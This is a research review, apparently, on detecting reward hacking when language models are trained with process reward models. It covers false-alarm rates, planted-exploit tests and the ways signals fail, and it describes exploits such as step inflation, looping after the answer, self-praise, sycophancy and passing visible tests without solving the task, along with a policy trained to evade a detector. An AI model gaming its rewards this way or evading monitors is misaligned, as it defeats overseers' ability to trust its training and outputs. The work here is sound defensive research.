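Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint makes sense when held-out accuracy has already dropped or when the exploit appears in most responses. Restarting with the same reward will probably lead to the same exploit, so the reward has to change too. The earlier checkpoint may also show the exploit at a low rate. If its highest-scoring responses already include it, an older checkpoint is safer but means repeating more training.

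Continuing from the current checkpoint with a changed reward saves that work. This is reasonable when accuracy is intact and ordinary solutions are still common, as they seem to have been during the step inflation that Rahman and colleagues describe. With PPO, the value model will still predict the old reward at first, so early updates after the change may be poor. Briefly training only the value model could help.

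Retraining the PRM also changes the reward, even if the formula stays the same. Cheng and colleagues recommend retraining it repeatedly as the policy changes, though they did not test this. Retraining is more useful for fixing an exploit than for confirming one, because it also alters the scores of ordinary solutions.

Stopping is the better choice when each repair leads to another exploit, or when there are too few known answers to tell whether the policy is improving. An earlier checkpoint may still be useful. The best one that Cheng and colleagues got from the PRM alone matched a policy trained entirely on known answers, even though the run later collapsed. Where known answers are plentiful, the small gains that Gao and colleagues found are also a reason to drop the PRM and finish the run on the success reward alone.

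## How often the signals are wrong

Branching from a checkpoint can take hundreds of GPU-hours, so a team that branches in response to an alarm needs to know how often such alarms are false. Nobody seems to have measured this for PRM training. No published study appears to label a set of training runs as exploited or healthy and count how often a rising step count or a falling accuracy matches the label.

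A study of 20 exploited and 20 healthy runs would take about 51,000 GPU-hours if each run took the 1,280 that Gao and colleagues needed for a 7-billion-parameter policy. A signal that gave no false alarms in the 20 healthy runs could still have an actual false alarm rate of up to 14%.

In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that exploits are too varied for one standard benchmark, and that detectors tuned to a fixed set of known exploits would miss new ones. That is a good reason to keep adding exploits to a test set, but estimating error rates even for known exploits requires labelled runs.

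### Why case reports give no error rates

Nearly everything known about PRM exploitation comes from case reports, usually of runs that visibly failed. Researchers rarely have reason to report a signal that changes in a healthy run, so false alarms go uncounted. Misses go uncounted too, because an exploit that lowers accuracy slightly without causing a collapse may go unnoticed. For example, the run in which Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues saw step inflation looked poor only when compared with three other runs.

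Researchers also tend to pick out the warning sign after the failure. If a team logs 20 independent quantities, and each has a 10% chance of moving oddly just before a collapse for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least one does is 88%. In hindsight, that change will look like a warning.

Response length alone is clearly a poor sign of PRM exploitation. Responses got longer in nine of the ten models that Zeng and colleagues trained without a PRM, so a rule that flags longer responses would have raised a false alarm for all nine. With so few runs, the true false alarm rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. A rule that flags truncation rates above 5% would have raised far fewer false alarms, because most of the ten runs stayed below that level. Healthy policies trained on a PRM may behave differently from these models.

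### What one alarm is worth

Suppose that 10 of 100 checkpoints are exploited, and that a signal fires at 80% of these and 15% of the healthy ones. These rates are invented, but they would be respectable for a detector. On average, the signal fires at 8 exploited checkpoints and 13.5 healthy ones, so only about 37% of its alarms are true. The absence of an alarm is more informative, because only 2 of the 78.5 checkpoints without one, or about 2.5%, are exploited.

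The share of alarms that are true depends heavily on how common exploitation is. For the same signal, that share would be 84% if half the checkpoints were exploited and 10% if only two in 100 were. The reward formula gives some idea of how likely exploitation is in a given run. Every run that Cheng and colleagues trained on the PRM alone eventually collapsed, so an alarm late in such a run is probably true. The same alarm deserves more doubt when the formula caps the step scores and the policy also earns a success reward.

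Error rates are more useful per run than per checkpoint, because counting checkpoints can exaggerate how much evidence there is. If a policy changes the layout of its solutions at training step 100 of 500, the number of steps in its solutions may stay high at all 40 remaining evaluations. Counting by checkpoint would then record 40 false alarms for one harmless change.

### A test with planted exploits

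The closest published test comes from a different kind of training, in which a language model judges answers against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes CHERRL, a training environment with a known exploit. One judge scores each answer normally, which gives the clean reward. A second judge adds 0.5 to the reward if the answer contains a single irrelevant feature, such as a particular word or a sentence praising the answer. The policy trains on the total, while the researchers track both parts.

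Researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy with GRPO on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. Each task had four versions, each with a bonus for one feature: specific words, a warm tone, self-praise or a set format. In six of the eight settings, the total reward kept rising while the clean reward fell or levelled off. No hacking appeared with the tone bonus on instructions or the format bonus on health questions. The researchers suspect that the policy had not yet discovered these features because they are so rare in those tasks.

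The start of hacking is dated to the first step at which two smoothed measures both pass their thresholds. The measures are the gap between total and clean reward and the share of top-scoring answers that contain the feature. The calculation is repeated with 12 pairs of thresholds, and the most common result becomes the official start. The lowest threshold for the gap is 0.08, so at least 16% of answers already earn the bonus by then.

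Their detector is a language-model agent that reads the training log, including prompts, answers, total scores and rubrics, but cannot see the clean reward. It compares early and late answers, proposes a possible shortcut, counts how often the shortcut appears at several checkpoints and narrows down when it began to spread. They compared the detector with a simpler monitor that reads three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

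| Task and bonus | Start of hacking (range) | Agent's estimate | Simple monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |
| Instructions, specific words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| Health, specific words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | No alarm |
| Health, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | No alarm |
| Health, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | No alarm |

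The agent found all six exploits, with an average error of 20 steps. The simple monitor missed three, with or without access to the scores. Wang, Hao and colleagues argue that a single answer can look fluent and harmless, and that the shortcut becomes visible only when early answers are compared with late ones. Anyone who reads a PRM-trained policy's responses from one checkpoint at a time could miss an exploit for the same reason.

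Six detections out of six are consistent with a true detection rate as low as 61%. The false alarm rate is unknown because the paper reports no detector results for the two settings without hacking. The agent also had the complete log, including late steps where the exploit was obvious, so it estimated the start of hacking in hindsight rather than during training. In an earlier trial on one of the same six logs, the agent used a different language model, compared only the first and last checkpoints, and put the start at step 631 instead of 116. If the researchers improved the method after seeing such failures, its scores on these logs may somewhat overstate its accuracy.

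The agent was also less accurate at explaining exploits than at estimating when they began. A version built on another model was off by only one step in estimating when self-praise on health questions began, but it described the exploit as a formatting template. A team relying on that description might have fixed the wrong part of the reward.

All of CHERRL's exploits leave recognisable wording or layout. Filler steps in mathematics would probably be just as easy to find. A sound plan that never reaches a calculation could be harder to find, because its wording can be ordinary.

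### Exploits hidden in an average

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured false alarms and misses for individual responses rather than training runs. Their reward models score whole responses. They studied three exploits: agreeing with users who are wrong (sycophancy), writing at needless length, and passing visible software tests without solving the task (code gaming).

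The Auditor is a classifier trained on the reward model's internal activations. Its training examples included responses from a second policy that learned to exploit the reward model while evading the Auditor. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy.

| Exploit | Genuine responses above a reward of 0.85 | Exploiting responses above 0.85 | Share of policy outputs that drifted into exploitation | Auditor's false alarms | Auditor's misses |
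|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 32 | 74 | 26% | 6.8% | 8.6% |
| Length | 10 | 109 | 40% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Code gaming | 2 | 303 | 42% | 5.6% | 5.2% |

Both genuine and exploiting responses can receive rewards above 0.85, so a high reward alone is not enough to tell them apart. The exploiting responses formed a growing subgroup, and the policy did not shift uniformly.

An average can hide a subgroup of responses whose scores have risen sharply. If 26% of responses rise from a process score of 0.6 to 0.9 and the rest stay at 0.6, the mean becomes 0.68, which looks like modest progress by the whole policy, whereas a histogram would show two peaks. Average accuracy can also hide the change for a while. If a policy that solves 60% of problems stops attempting a random tenth of them, its accuracy drops by 6 points. When each checkpoint is tested on a different set of 500 problems, that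 is about the smallest drop that can be distinguished from noise.

The Auditor's error rates are low, but when exploitation is still rare, most of its alarms would be false. If 1% of high-scoring responses were sycophantic exploits, only about 12% of the responses it flagged would be exploits. If 10% were, 60% of the flagged responses would be exploits.

Those error rates may also be optimistic. The paper reports an average AUC of 0.82 for the Auditor, but the error rates in the table imply an AUC of at least 0.85 for every exploit. The two sets of figures must therefore come from different tests, and the one behind the AUC was presumably harder. The Auditor did worse still on exploits it had not trained on. Its AUC was 0.75 to 0.77 when it trained on sycophancy and was tested on length, or the reverse, but only 0.55 to 0.62 when either exploit was code gaming. That lower range is not far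 above chance, so a detector trained on known PRM exploits could easily miss a new one.

*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) compared automatic detectors with expert labels in games and simulated control tasks, rather than in language models. On 2,156 labelled episodes, the detectors caught 81.7% of the hacking, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct. One detector raises an alarm when the correlation between the training reward and the true objective drops by more than 0.5, which is similar to comparing the process score with accuracy.

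The 78.4% figure does not carry over to PRM training, because it depends on how common hacking was in those episodes. Shihab and colleagues also chose their thresholds by cross-validation on the same labelled set. In one place, the paper describes all 2,156 episodes as free of hacking, which would leave nothing to detect, so the figures warrant some caution even for games.

*RH-Detect* (2026) is a broader test of language models that read transcripts, combining 11 public datasets. AUCs on its main track range from 0.817 to 0.962. The four strongest models did worse on two of the datasets than on the others, so an average score may not predict how well a detector works on a new type of task. The benchmark does not test detection from training curves.

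### Innocent gaps between reward and accuracy

Reward and accuracy can diverge even when the model isn't exploiting the reward. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for signals that predict whether training on right answers will improve performance on new problems. Their main signal is the saturation step, the first step at which the average training reward reaches 99% of its highest value in the run.

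Three models were each trained on only eight mathematics problems. The gains below are on MATH-500, measured from the start of training to the saturation step.

| Model | Saturation step | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 points |

Early saturation separates the Llama model from the two Qwen models, but it does not rank the Qwen models correctly on this benchmark. In this form, it also cannot be used to detect exploitation during training, because the highest reward is known only after the run ends.

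The paper attributes early saturation to memorisation of the training problems. In a PRM run, a policy that had found an exploit would produce much the same curves, with reward quickly reaching its ceiling while held-out accuracy stayed flat. Accuracy on the training problems distinguishes the two, as it does with ordinary overfitting.

A normal reward curve is weak evidence that training is going well. When Rahman, Shen and colleagues replaced some of the known answers with wrong ones, the Llama model's reward curves in mathematics stayed nearly identical however many answers they replaced, but its test performance got worse once half of the answers were wrong. Varied output does not rule out a problem either, since the Llama model's responses were more varied than Qwen's even though it generalised less well.

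Training reward is a poor guide to accuracy when comparing runs that use different training problems. *CircuitLens* (2026) compared several ways of choosing mathematics problems for training that rewards correct answers. Across the runs, the correlation between training reward and later accuracy was −0.18, and the selection with the lowest reward, 0.265, produced the best score on GSM8K. A low reward may just mean that the problems were hard. Differences in problem difficulty do not explain a gap between reward and accuracy that opens within one run on a fixed set of problems.

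Held-out tests can also flag legitimate work. *EvilGenie* (2025), a coding benchmark, compares each program's results on visible and hidden tests. Human reviewers found legitimate programs that passed the visible tests but failed a single hidden test because they were slow or overlooked an unusual case. Failing only one test helped to distinguish them from exploits. In mathematics, a large fall in accuracy is likewise much stronger evidence of exploitation than a small one.

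KL distance from the starting policy can miss exploitation or flag it falsely. Wang, Tian and colleagues point out that it adds up changes in token probabilities without regard to what those changes mean. A policy can therefore adopt a simple exploit while its KL distance stays small. Genuine learning also raises the distance, so a large value is only weak evidence of exploitation.

### Combining signals

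A second signal can make an alarm more convincing, provided its errors have different causes from the first's. This example adds a second signal to the invented one from before, with the same error rates. The first three rows of the table assume no signal, one signal, or two independent signals. The last row assumes that the second signal also fires on 60% of the first one's false alarms and 90% of its true alarms.

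| Rule for raising an alarm | Exploited checkpoints caught, of 10 | Healthy checkpoints flagged, of 90 | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal fires | 8.0 | 13.5 | 37% |
| Both fire, independent errors | 6.4 | 2.0 | 76% |
| Either fires, independent errors | 9.6 | 25.0 | 28% |
| Both fire, overlapping errors | 7.2 | 8.1 | 47% |

Requiring both signals before raising an alarm doubles the share of alarms that are true if the signals' errors are independent, but it also misses more exploitation. Most of the improvement disappears when the errors overlap.

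Signals that come from the response text are likely to overlap. Step count, response length and truncation can all rise because the policy is attempting harder problems, and a change of prompt can shift all three at once. When they move together, they may all reflect a single change unrelated to exploitation.

Accuracy on a fixed held-out test set adds more information than the other signals, because harder training problems do not affect it and most of its small errors come from sampling. It is not fully independent of them, since an unstable optimiser can lower accuracy and lengthen responses at the same time. A second, independently built PRM may also help.

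A team can estimate how much the signals' errors overlap from control runs that use only the success reward. Two signals that each fire at 15% of the control checkpoints would fire together at about 2% if their errors were independent. If they fire together at 9%, as in the last row of the table, the second signal adds little. In that case, the text signals, which are easy to compute, are best used to decide when to run an accuracy test or read responses, and their agreement should not count as confirmation.

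### How much warning the published runs gave

Even an accurate warning is of little use if it comes after the collapse, so the table compares the published runs by the gap between the first reported sign and the failure. In several runs, the first sign may have appeared earlier than reported, because nobody logged every signal at every step.

| Run | First reported sign | Failure | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
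| Cheng and colleagues, summed step scores | None before the collapse | Step 25 | None reported |
| Cheng and colleagues, minimum score, PRM alone | None before the fall | Around step 270 | None reported |
| Cheng and colleagues, minimum score at double weight, some known answers | Truncated and repetitive right answers at step 361 | Step 365 | 4 steps |
| Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, final verdict without format rules | Reward climbing to 1.0 within 50 to 100 steps | Accuracy near zero over the same period | None reported |
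| Tan and colleagues, whole-solution judge alone | Accuracy down 5 points by about step 400 | Final collapse after step 600 | About 200 steps |
| Joarder and colleagues, self-certainty, no PRM | Entropy near zero by step 60 | Accuracy 22.4% at step 160 and 0.0% at step 340 | At least 100 steps |
| Joarder and colleagues, agreement, no PRM | Length and entropy rise after the collapse | Between steps 120 and 140 | None |

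Only one PRM run has a measured warning time, which was four steps. The longer warning times come from runs with other kinds of reward. Studies also use different numbers of responses per step and different learning rates, so 200 steps in one run may not represent 50 times as much training as four steps in another.

The time of failure probably varies between repeats of the same run. In reinforcement learning for coding, *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that the start of widespread hacking differed substantially between training recipes and between repeated runs. How often the policy hacked at the beginning did not determine when hacking took over. The paper's simulator, trained on a handful of smaller runs, predicts a range of likely starting points for widespread hacking. Using it to choose the order of training tasks gave runs that lasted 96.6% longer without hacking. A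 team could use a similar forecast to decide when to watch a PRM run most closely, but the method has so far been used for coding.

Another possible predictor in CHERRL is whether a rewarded feature was more common in good answers or in bad ones during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. The three features that were about as common in both took over before step 120. The two self-praise features, which were much more common in bad answers, took over only after step 450. Raising the bonus for specific words on health questions from 0.3 to 1.0 also moved the start of hacking from step 133 to step 70. In a PRM run, the first habit to count is therefore one that earns a lot of process reward and often accompanies right answers, although six runs are a small basis for a rule.

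Catching a four-step warning requires checking the signals at every step. Even a 1% false alarm rate per check would then stop a healthy 500-step run about five times.

Truncated right answers come closer than most signals to being rare enough to justify pausing a run. Cheng and colleagues' run produced roughly 90,000 right answers before the first truncated one, but the true rate could still be one in 30,000. That would give about four false alarms in a healthy 500-step run with 256 right answers per step. Pausing only when two appear in the same step would reduce this to about one false alarm in 50 runs, if they occur independently. Waiting for two should add little delay when the exploit spreads as abruptly as it did in that run.

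### Rating each signal

In the table, "(M)" marks a rating based on a measurement in at least one study. The other ratings are judgements based on the reward formulas and how each signal works. None of the measurements is an error rate for detecting PRM exploitation.

| Signal | Catches | Misses | Innocent causes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process score rises while held-out accuracy falls | Collapses (M) | Small losses, and exploits limited to problems without known answers | Test noise (M); a gradual decline that also occurs with random scores (M) | About 10% more solutions to write |
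| AUC of the process score within each problem | A PRM that has begun to favour wrong answers | Padding added equally to all responses | Subtler mistakes by a better policy | Several solutions to each test problem |
| Step count with tokens per step | Step inflation and merging (M) | Padding inside existing steps | New layout or harder problems | Almost none |
| Response length | Heavy padding (M) | Short exploits, and step splitting | Better reasoning (M); length bias in GRPO (M) | Almost none |
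| Truncated right answers | Looping after the answer (M, one run) | Exploits that end normally | A length limit that is too low | Almost none, but needed at every step |
| Repetition score | Repeated text (M) | Near-synonyms and new filler | Format errors early in training (M) | Little computing |
| Second PRM | Weaknesses of the training PRM alone | Weaknesses that both PRMs share | Responses that are unfamiliar to the second PRM | One more scoring pass |
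| Reading early and late responses | Exploits that nobody predicted (M) | Exploits that look sound one response at a time (M) | Odd but useful habits | Hours of a reader's time |
| KL distance | Large changes of any kind | Cheap exploits that change few tokens (M) | Genuine learning | Almost none |
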